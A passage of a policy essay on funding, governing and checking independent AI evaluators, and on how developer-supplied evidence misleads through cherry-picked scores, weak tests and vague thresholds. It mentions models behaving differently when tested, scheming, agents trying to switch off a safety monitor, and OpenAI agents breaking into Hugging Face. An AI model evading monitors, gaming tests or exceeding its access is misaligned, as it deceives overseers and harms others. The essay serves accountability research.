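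For now, the examined company chooses and pays its examiner, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Accenture has a reputation to protect, and there is no sign that Faculty has softened a finding. But CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that the partners plan to work with other developers, who will be watching how Faculty treats its first client.

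On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask developers to use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. A fixed fee from a developer would meet the last condition, but the evaluator would still want the developer to renew its contract. The signatories therefore also ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but they do not specify who should provide it.

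METR relies on donations instead. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in the whole of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). In October 2024 it also secured about $17 million from a group of donors, as part of a $38 million grant for work on dangerous capabilities (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR turns down donations from employees of frontier developers, and it accepted no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack. Its funders include AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office.

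METR still depends on developers. They give it significant amounts of free model use, which would be expensive to replace, and it cannot study an unreleased model without their consent. Donors can have interests too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. His criticism does not show that METR has favoured Anthropic, and METR's finding that the company's public report understated how much AI was accelerating its research is evidence that it has not. But a charity has no guaranteed income, and funding of $71 million in a year when AI dominates the news is weak evidence of what donors will give in 2030.

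### Four ways to fund a public body

The legislature, developers or both could fund a public body. Each source of funding gives someone a way to influence or weaken the body.

| Source of money | How someone could capture the body | How someone could starve it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Politicians hint that next year's budget depends on a convenient report | One vote ends the funding |
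| Multi-year settlement | Pressure builds in the year before renewal | A fixed sum buys less as salaries and computing costs rise |
| Levy on developers | Developers bargain over the rate and what the money may pay for | Companies refuse to pay or challenge the levy in court |
| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | The people who assign work favour evaluators that developers like | The fund does not grow with the number of models |

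An annual appropriation keeps the body accountable to elected politicians, but it also lets them close it as easily as Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment. A multi-year settlement gives the body time to publish several unwelcome reports before anyone can cut its funding in response. But nobody knows what testing will cost in three years. Even at 3 per cent annual inflation, a sum fixed in cash for five years buys 11 per cent less in the fifth year than in the first, and computing bills could rise much faster if models keep taking on longer tasks.

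A levy puts the cost on the companies that create the risk. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors, collects compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers. Frontier developers could easily afford something similar. If five of them split an annual budget of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million. The FRONTIER Act's strictest rules apply only to companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so three years of the levy would be at most 0.6 per cent of that spending.

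With so few payers, however, each has leverage. A company that withheld its share in a dispute over an unfavourable report would remove a fifth of the budget. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require payment in advance, make unpaid fees enforceable and provide for a reserve. A legislature should also set the rate by a formula, because developers who renegotiate the levy every few years can use each round to ask for gentler treatment.

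### A fund that chooses the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues have designed a pooled fund to pay independent verification organisations like those in the FRONTIER Act. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a larger market for evaluation, but their design directly addresses the problem in Gujarat.

One public or nonprofit body would decide which evaluators are qualified and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator, housed in the same body but governed separately, would collect fees from developers on a sliding scale, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. Neither developers nor evaluators could take part in governing the administrator. The administrator would publish an independent audit of its accounts each year, and another public authority would approve its budget.

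Evaluators would bid for a job by submitting a plan. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms, would first reject bids that lacked the necessary methods, staff or security, then compare the costs of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a skill, but could not pick the replacement. The evaluator would be paid in stages, for example on delivering its evidence and its final report, and would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

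The administrator would divide the money into five accounts. The first would fund the evaluations, which are the largest jobs. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The other three accounts would cover shared methods and training for new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.

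This design leaves more to human judgement than the one in Gujarat, where a lottery matched auditors to plants. A committee choosing among bids can come to prefer evaluators who cause little trouble. The reserve would also pay for repeat tests only in response to a documented risk or a problem with the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing some evaluations at random, but a review of the paperwork may miss a carelessly run test. Repeating a random share of the tests themselves would be better, because evaluators who cannot predict which tests will be repeated have to take care over all of them.

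A multi-year settlement from the legislature and a levy on developers could together fund a public analytic body. The settlement would pay its analysts, so that no judgement depended on a developer's money. The levy would pay for the tests it commissioned, since those costs rise with the number of models that companies release. If developers withheld the levy, the body could still publish conclusions drawn from documents and say which tests it could not afford.

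### Appointing and removing the leaders

Secure funding gives limited protection if a minister can replace the person who decides how to spend it. An AI body could have a committee veto like the one that protects the OBR's leaders, and staggered terms so that one government could not choose the whole leadership at once. The law should also set a deadline for filling a vacancy, which the OBR's does not, and let the legislature's committee make the appointment if the minister misses the deadline.

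An AI body needs protection from companies as well. Developers could suggest candidates or point out conflicts of interest, but they should not have a vote. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, shows how far a company can go in limiting its own control. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees must agree before a contract is ended early. Meta cannot sack a member who rules against it, but the board needs periodic top-ups from Meta to survive.

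### Shares, side business and the next job

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several ways an assessor can come to depend on a developer without taking a bribe. The assessor may rely on repeat contracts, own shares in the company or hope to work there later, and each of these calls for a different rule.

Shares are the simplest to deal with in principle. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member own shares in it directly. But someone with shares in OpenAI could still gain from a harsh report on Anthropic, so permanent staff of a public body should own no shares in any developer. Former employees of developers often cannot sell their shares straight away, so the body would need to let them join if they promise to sell as soon as they can, and keep them off decisions about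 frontier developers until they have sold.

Consulting work compromised Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 now stops auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban on evaluators selling advice on how to fix the faults they find. A large consultancy could find this harder to accept than a small nonprofit, because it may earn far more from advice than from evaluation.

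The influence of a staff member's next job is the hardest to control. An analyst who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it. A cooling-off period, during which former staff may not work for a company they examined, weakens that incentive by delaying the reward. It also makes working for the body less attractive, particularly in a field where a year away from the newest models can make someone's knowledge out of date. A fair rule might last one year for analysts and two for leaders, cover only the companies they had examined, and include pay for those it kept out of work. Without that pay, the body would recruit mainly people who could afford to go without a salary.

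Pay also matters when recruiting staff. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body may need to be exempt from government salary caps. It could not match a developer's shares, but it could pay enough that able testers would not have to make a large financial sacrifice to join. In Gujarat, auditors under the new system earned nearly twice the usual fee, although Duflo and colleagues doubt that the money would have changed much without the repeat visits. An oversight body that pays higher salaries should also check the quality of its testers' work regularly.

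### A small workforce with close ties to developers

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. It supplied two employees and a contractor for the Hugging Face review. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff were working inside Anthropic by mid-October. If METR sent six people to each of five developers, it would need 30, well over half its staff, in addition to those doing its other research.

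Many of these people know one another. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR has also hired from Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who describe "cultural or social entanglement" and warn of a "monoculture" in which both sides think alike about risk. An evaluator and a developer who learned the field together may overlook the same danger, even if neither would hide it.

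These ties also help evaluators. A former employee knows which internal records exist and which official answer sounds wrong. But evaluators can easily lose this help. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, a public body should not have to rely on personal ties to learn what to ask for.

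### Whether strict rules would exclude the people who can do the work

Someone who has never worked for a developer, owns no shares and has no friends in the industry may be independent but unable to run the tests. This is a serious objection to banning people who have worked for a developer, because the ban would exclude them permanently. The objection is not serious for bans on shares, side business or payment by results, because most people can give these up.

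Suppose 60 people can lead a frontier evaluation, and 40 of them used to work for one of five developers, eight from each. Barring anyone who has worked for any developer leaves 20 people, while barring people only from evaluating their own former employer leaves 52 for each evaluation. The second rule would not remove every bias, since someone who left OpenAI may still admire it or want to see a rival embarrassed, but it deals with the most obvious conflicts and excludes far fewer people.

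The Gujarat case gives some support to the narrower rule. The same audit firms reported more honestly once the plants no longer chose them, so the state did not have to find new auditors with no ties to industry. However, the firms' incentive to misreport was mainly financial, and an evaluator who shares a developer's beliefs about AI will still hold them when someone else pays the salary. Kalkar and colleagues accept that disclosure and recusal work better for financial conflicts of interest than for ideological ones, and that nobody yet has a good way to measure ideological conflicts.

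A body can reduce its dependence on this small group by using its members only for work that needs their expertise. Statisticians can check whether a staff survey supports a claim about productivity, and accountants can trace a figure back to the records behind it. Security specialists from banks or the intelligence services can judge whether a simulated network resembles a real one. Former employees of a developer could explain its systems to colleagues, who would then write the judgement. The body could also train new evaluators and test them by slipping cases with known answers into their ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do.

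In its first years, a body might have only one person who understands a particular model, and that person might have helped build it. The body should still use that person, but it should state the conflict of interest at the top of the report and pay a second team to repeat the most important test. If no second team exists, the body should give its finding less weight and say why.

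## How evidence supplied by companies can mislead

Even an evaluator with secure funding and no shares in any developer relies largely on what developers provide, because they hold the data, logs and model access that evaluations require. Kalkar and colleagues point out that this lets developers largely control what evaluators assess, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. A developer with this control can give readers a wrong impression without publishing any false numbers. The table lists five ways this can happen.

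| Route | What the developer does | Why its statement is still true |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which results to show | Tests ten variants and publishes the best score | One variant did get that score |
| Weak elicitation | Gives the model few attempts or poor tools, then reports that it failed | The model did fail |
| Testing a different version | Publishes a score from a version that customers never receive | The tested version earned the score |
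| Too little time or access | Lets outsiders in for a few days, then reports that they found no serious fault | They found none |
| Defining the measure | Picks the unit, the test or the pass mark | The model met the definition |

Evidence supplied by companies can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. A team with a launch date may give outside testers only three days because that is all the time it has.

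### Publishing the best of several scores

Suppose a developer builds ten equally good variants of a model and tests each one. Each score has a standard error of 3 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 3 points of the variant's true ability. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score almost certainly overstates the variant's true ability. Each score is as likely to be too low as too high, so the chance that all ten are too low is only 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024.

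If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the published score overstates the model's ability by an average of 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6 points. The same calculation for other numbers of variants gives the following results.

| Variants tested | Largest error on average, in standard errors | Average overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|
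| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |

Without knowing how many variants the developer tried, a reader who sees one score cannot tell whether to subtract nothing or 6.7 points. A test with four times as many questions would halve the standard error and therefore the overstatement.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some developers test unreleased variants privately and publish only the result they preferred. The researchers collected votes between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its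 Llama 4 models.

These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

Only Meta and the site know what the unpublished variants scored, so anyone else has to estimate how much Meta might have gained. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error of each score is about 6.3 points. If all 27 variants had been equally good, publishing the best score would have added about 13 points on average.

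The researchers entered the same model twice under different names to see how much chance alone could affect its ranking. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052. A model 17 points ahead of another wins only about 52 per cent of their head-to-head votes, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

LMArena, which ran the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the two copies was within the expected statistical noise. That is correct, but it supports the researchers' argument, because a developer that can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

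The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the researchers give a figure of 17.7 points in their appendix, but their formula sets an upper limit, and the exact average is about 14. LMArena's estimate for 50 tests is close to that, at about 11 points. In their summary, the researchers claim a much larger benefit of about 100 points from ten variants, although in their main text they give about 50 points from 20. Both larger figures come from a simulation in which the variants differ in quality, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily.

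This objection matters because choosing the best of several variants is partly ordinary product development. If the true abilities of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each test has a standard error of 6.3, the highest score will be about 47 points above the variants' average ability. Only about 4 of those points are luck. The other 43 come from picking a variant that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, which is too harsh if the developer then releases the variant it picked.

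LMArena can correct for luck by collecting more votes after a model's release. Luck helps to determine which variant scores highest in private testing, but it will not systematically raise that variant's score in later votes. Combining equal numbers of old and new votes halves the overstatement, and counting only new votes removes it. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Published scores should therefore become more accurate over time, but developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw them, and readers cannot tell how many they tried.

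### The trials that drug companies did not publish

Researchers can rarely measure how much selective publication distorts a whole field, because they can't see the unpublished results. Drug trials are an exception, because companies seeking approval in the United States must register in advance all the trials they intend to rely on. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore has results for failed trials that were never published in a journal.

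In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, and 11 of the 14 that were published gave the impression of a positive result, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

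| | FDA files | Journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 |
| Trials presented as positive | 38 | 48 |
| Share positive | 51% | 94% |

A doctor who had read every published article would have thought nearly all the trials had succeeded, when only about half had. The drugs' average effect was 32 per cent larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

Unpublished trials explain only part of this. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10 per cent smaller in the FDA's files than in the journals, even though results from every fluoxetine trial in those files had been published. For nefazodone, it was 41 per cent smaller. Some articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. In a later set of 105 trials, ten negative trials were reported as positive in this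 way. A developer could do the same with an evaluation that produces several measures, by choosing which one to headline after seeing the results.

The FDA's files were useful because people outside the agency could obtain them, though not in full. When another group of researchers requested the files on six antidepressants, the FDA left out the average improvement in nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found data for four of the nine on a drug company's website, as they report in *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*.

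AI has no comparable set of files. A developer who dislikes a test result can change the test and run it again, and outsiders may never learn about the first attempt.

### Weak tests and the wrong model

A developer can make its model look more capable by choosing the best result, or make it look harmless by testing it with little effort. Suppose a model can break into a network in 5 per cent of attempts. If the developer allows one attempt, it will probably report that the model failed. With 20 independent attempts, the model would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20), and a real attacker could easily try 20 times.

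A company's test can understate a model's abilities without anyone sabotaging it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, because a low score made its product look bad. In a test of whether the model can help someone make a weapon, a low score is good for the company, so its staff have less reason to check whether the harness is limiting the model's performance. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

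A score can also belong to a model that the public cannot use. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 model Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because the model they tried seemed worse than others ranked below it. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation and released a different one. Arena now requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

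Testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, could receive answers from a different model without knowing it. Anthropic's automated filters screened every prompt for questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In its own apps, Anthropic sent flagged prompts to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Testers who did not search the logs would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

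Testers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal when the filter flagged a prompt. They could then count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Opus. Vals AI published results for both methods.

| Vals AI test | Opus answers refused prompts | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

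The choice barely affected the overall index, but it changed the model's rank on the science test by 92 places. A chemist deciding whether to pay for Fable 5 might care most about the lower score, because it reflects how often the model refuses to help. Neither score measures what a thief could do with a stolen copy that had no filters. That would require testing Claude Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

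Separating the two models' answers is of limited help. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks where Opus took over. Opus may have done worse because it is a weaker model, or because the filters flagged harder tasks. Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, so a careful measurement may soon be out of date.

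Anthropic used the filters for a legitimate reason, to stop people misusing the model. Even when a developer acts in good faith, a public body would have to ask which model produced each answer.

### Too little time, and questions nobody knew to ask

A short test can produce a reassuring report because the testers ran out of time. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that takes skilled testers an average of 40 hours to find, and they are equally likely to find it in any hour of searching. If the developer allows ten hours, there is a 78 per cent chance that they will miss the flaw and report no serious problem. With 120 hours, that chance falls to 5 per cent.

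Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded very fast results. Ordinary terms of service can also exclude testers. Anthropic required everyone who used Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms because Anthropic would have had a copy of ARC Prize's secret questions.

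A legal right to information does not guarantee that an examiner sees everything important. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had such a right while preparing its March 2024 forecast, but the Treasury still left out information about pressure on that year's budgets (OBR, *Review of the March 2024 forecast for departmental expenditure limits*, 2024).

At a meeting on 8 February, the Treasury advised the OBR to assume that departments would spend £2.9 billion less than their limits on day-to-day costs in 2024–25. The OBR accepted this and forecast spending of £430.2 billion. That July, a new government published an estimate that spending was on course to exceed the plans by £21.9 billion, and the OBR began a review. It asked the Treasury how much of this officials had known about in February, and the Treasury said £9.5 billion.

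| Treasury estimate in February 2024 | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Pressures on departments' day-to-day budgets | 23.8 |
| Less the reserve for unexpected costs | −12.7 |
| Less pressures the Treasury expected to fade during the year | −4.6 |
| Plus the underspend assumed in the forecast | +2.9 |
| Pressures above the forecast (figures do not add exactly because of rounding) | 9.5 |

The Treasury said its advice had assumed that the government would change its spending policies during the year to stay within the limits, but it had not identified or announced any such changes by the March Budget. After the February meeting it also took £3.5 billion from the reserve for the health service and local councils, again without telling the OBR.

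The OBR concluded that it would have reached "a materially different judgement" if it had known. It would very likely have dropped the assumed underspend, but it could not say how much higher its forecast would have been, because it had never had the chance to question the Treasury's savings plans. When asked whether the review confirmed the new chancellor's figure of about £22 billion, Hughes gave the £9.5 billion and the same caveat in *Letter to Meg Hillier DEL Review*. The rest of the £21.9 billion is not evidence of concealment in February, because costs and policies changed between then and July.

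The OBR's legal right to information did not help because the OBR did not know there was anything to ask for. Its memorandum with the Treasury required officials there to raise problems with the forecast themselves, but they did not. The OBR had also become less demanding. Its year-ahead forecasts of this spending had been out by an average of only 0.3 per cent in the nine years before the pandemic, so its discussions with the Treasury were less formal and detailed than those on tax. A body that examines AI companies might likewise be tempted to question a developer less closely after several accurate reports.

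The Treasury and the OBR agreed on ten changes. The OBR can now forecast overspending by departments as well as underspending, and meets their finance directors before each forecast. The Treasury has to provide figures for each department, report every quarter on the reserve, and update the OBR on any changes until the forecast comes out. A member of the Treasury's board must sign off its written submission, which makes it harder for the Treasury to blame an omission on a junior official. The OBR may also publish what it receives, within the limits of the memorandum.

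### Paying for the test or setting the pass mark

Developers also influence the tests themselves, and giving outsiders full access would not remove this problem. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. In January 2025 Epoch AI publicly acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding.

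Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back for its own checks. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But most readers of the December announcement did not know about the arrangement, so they could not take it into account.

Seeing a test's questions can help a developer even if it never trains a model on those exact questions. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model in the same way, except that examples from Chatbot Arena made up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training data. They then compared each copy with one of Meta's models on 500 questions that earlier users of the site had asked.

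| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-style questions | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training a model on similar questions more than doubled its win rate but did not improve its general knowledge. LMArena objected that an AI judge had marked the answers and that a fixed set of questions does not represent the live site. That is a good reason not to expect the same gain on the live leaderboard, but the experiment is still useful evidence that a developer can raise a model's score on one kind of test without making the model better at much else.

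Developers have even more influence over tests of danger, because they usually decide what counts as dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

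No company scored 25 per cent or more for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. If a company promises to pause when a risk becomes unacceptable, and also decides what is acceptable, an outsider cannot show that it broke its promise. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together. Some had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

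The scores depend partly on the researchers' choice of criteria, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. Low scores are also unsurprising in such a young field, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The companies could therefore have been much more specific using existing methods.

Vague wording also has legal consequences. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The state can check a promise of 200 hours of outside testing much more easily than a promise of testing "as appropriate", so the law could reward companies that commit to less. OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern" was similarly hard to check because it had no stated success rate.

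### When silence reveals bad news

Some economists would expect many of these problems to solve themselves. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller who withholds information about a product reveals that the information is bad. They assumed that sellers can stay silent but cannot get away with lying.

Suppose five developers have run the same test of their safeguards and scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Customers know these are the five scores but not which developer got which. If all five stay silent, customers assume each scored the average, 50. That is lower than the real scores of the developers with 70 and 90, so they publish. The remaining scores are 10, 30 and 50, which average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. That leaves 10 and 30, which average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 is still silent,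 and customers can infer its score.

If this worked in practice, a public body would have little to do beyond punishing lies. For AI, its success depends on whether readers know that the information exists, can verify what a company publishes, and treat silence with suspicion.

Readers often do not know what information exists. Suppose customers believe that half of all developers never ran the safeguard test, and that those developers' safeguards are average. A silent developer may then have a bad score or no score at all. If the developers with 10 and 30 keep quiet, the customers' best estimate for any silent developer is

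(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 30) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 41.

Both developers look better than they are, so neither has a reason to publish the evidence that would correct that impression. Meta similarly had no reason to disclose its unpublished variants before researchers found them, and the Treasury had no reason to disclose its budget pressures.

Some claims are easier for outsiders to verify than others. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a public model, although even this can go wrong, as in the Fable 5 case. Outsiders cannot rerun a staff survey or a count of internal research tasks. If readers cannot tell a true score of 90 from an invented one, a developer with a good score gains little by publishing it, so readers can infer little from its silence. The argument also applies only when a developer either tells the truth or says nothing. A developer that publishes only the best of 27 scores falls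 outside that choice, because the published score is accurate but readers have no obvious sign that the others were withheld.

Readers also tend to be too trusting. Turner's comparison covered antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Doctors could have asked throughout that time why so few failed trials appeared in the journals, but the gap persisted, perhaps because a doctor reads a few articles at a time and does not notice that others are missing. Similarly, few readers of Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed how unsure the company was.

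Suspicion of companies that withhold evidence can also be unfair. A developer may leave out the details of a test of its model's biological weapons capabilities because they would help someone make a weapon, or keep a training method secret from its competitors. Assuming the worst in every such case would punish companies for being careful, but readers who accept every appeal to security make it easy for companies to hide bad results.

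Grossman and Milgrom's argument therefore works best for well-known public benchmarks. If one leading developer leaves out its score on a test that all the others report, rivals and journalists notice, and they can often run the test themselves. The argument works worst for unreleased models, tests of safeguards and internal measures of research speed, because outsiders may not know that the evidence exists and could not check it if they did.

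## Access, checking and publication rights

An examiner needs a developer's own records, and an orderly way of checking them, to find out whether the developer has left something out. Before the work starts, the examiner also has to settle what it may publish, because a company that has seen an unwelcome finding has a strong reason to dispute the terms.

### A check from start to finish

Suppose a developer uses AI agents in its own research and runs a monitor, a program that reads what the agents do and flags harmful actions. The developer staged 6,000 test runs in which an agent tried something harmful, and claims that the monitor flagged 99 per cent of them. An analytic body wants to know whether to believe the claim.

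The body first registers its question, its tests and the result that would count against the claim. Otherwise it could pick the analysis with the most striking answer after seeing the data, as developers sometimes do. If publishing the plan would let the developer prepare for the tests, the body can instead publish a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the text. When the body later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the plan is unchanged.

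The developer then supplies a list of every version of the model and the monitor, and every test run, including runs that crashed or that staff abandoned. The list should include unfinished versions as well as finished models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that testing the final version is not enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. It wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the rewards used in training, and how the company responded to warning signs.

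Once the list is final, the body draws a random sample from it. For each sampled run, examiners compare the developer's entry with the original log to check that the developer recorded the result correctly. They then repeat the run with the same model and settings to see whether the result can be reproduced. Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, a single different outcome does not prove that the record was wrong, so examiners should repeat each run several times.

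They also interview the people who ran the tests, without a manager in the room, and ask which tests the team dropped and why. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees that "they help you find your blind spots".

Throughout the work, the body keeps a log of what it asked for, what the developer refused and why, and how each refusal affected the conclusions. The developer then gets a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to correct factual errors in the draft, such as the wrong version of the monitor being listed for a run. It cannot ask the body to soften its conclusions. The body publishes the report with a list of the corrections it accepted.

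Examiners may conclude that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient to say. Without the third option, they would have to guess. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, and marked METR's own view as "uncertain".

A developer might withhold records because it would rather have its claim rated "insufficient evidence" than "false". The body should therefore say why the evidence is insufficient. Readers should view a company that refused to show its records very differently from one whose claim is unsettled because nobody has run a suitable test.

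### How many records to check

If a share *p* of the records is wrong, and the body checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong record is approximately

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 per cent of items are wrong, 60 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95^60). If 1 per cent are wrong, the chance is about 45 per cent (1 − 0.99^60).

| Share of records that are wrong | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
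|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sixty checks are about as informative for 6,000 runs as for 6 million, which helps a small body examine a large company.

Whether 60 checks are enough depends on the claim. Suppose 5 per cent of the developer's 6,000 records wrongly show that the monitor flagged an action. The monitor then caught 94 per cent of harmful actions, not 99, and 60 checks would probably reveal a problem. If 1 per cent of the records are wrong in this way, the monitor caught 98 per cent and missed twice as many actions as the developer said, but 60 checks would find no bad records more than half the time.

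Finding an error also does not show how common errors are. If three of the 60 records are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 per cent. The body would need a larger sample before publishing a corrected figure for the monitor. It could also check every record of the most dangerous kind, such as runs in which an agent tried to switch the monitor off, but it should report those results separately because those records are not a random sample.

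### When the list is incomplete

These calculations assume that every record could be chosen. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 records are wrong, and the developer's list omits 250 of them. The list now has 5,750 records, of which 50 are wrong, and the chance that 60 checks find a wrong one falls from 95 to about 41 per cent. If the list omits all 300, the body would find nothing wrong even if it checked all 5,700 remaining records, and its report would make a misleading claim look more credible.

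A larger sample cannot fix this, so examiners have to check whether the list itself is complete. They can draw a sample of jobs from records the developer keeps for other reasons, such as computing bills or job-scheduling logs, and look for each one on the list. If the logs show a million hours of computing on monitor tests and the listed runs account for 700,000, somebody has to explain the other 300,000. Interviews can also reveal gaps, since an engineer may remember a week of tests that was never recorded.

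Outside investigators ran into this problem in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. There is no evidence that OpenAI withheld the transcripts on purpose. If the investigators had accepted the first set, they would have drawn conclusions from a partial record, however carefully they sampled it.

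### What METR could see and what it could publish

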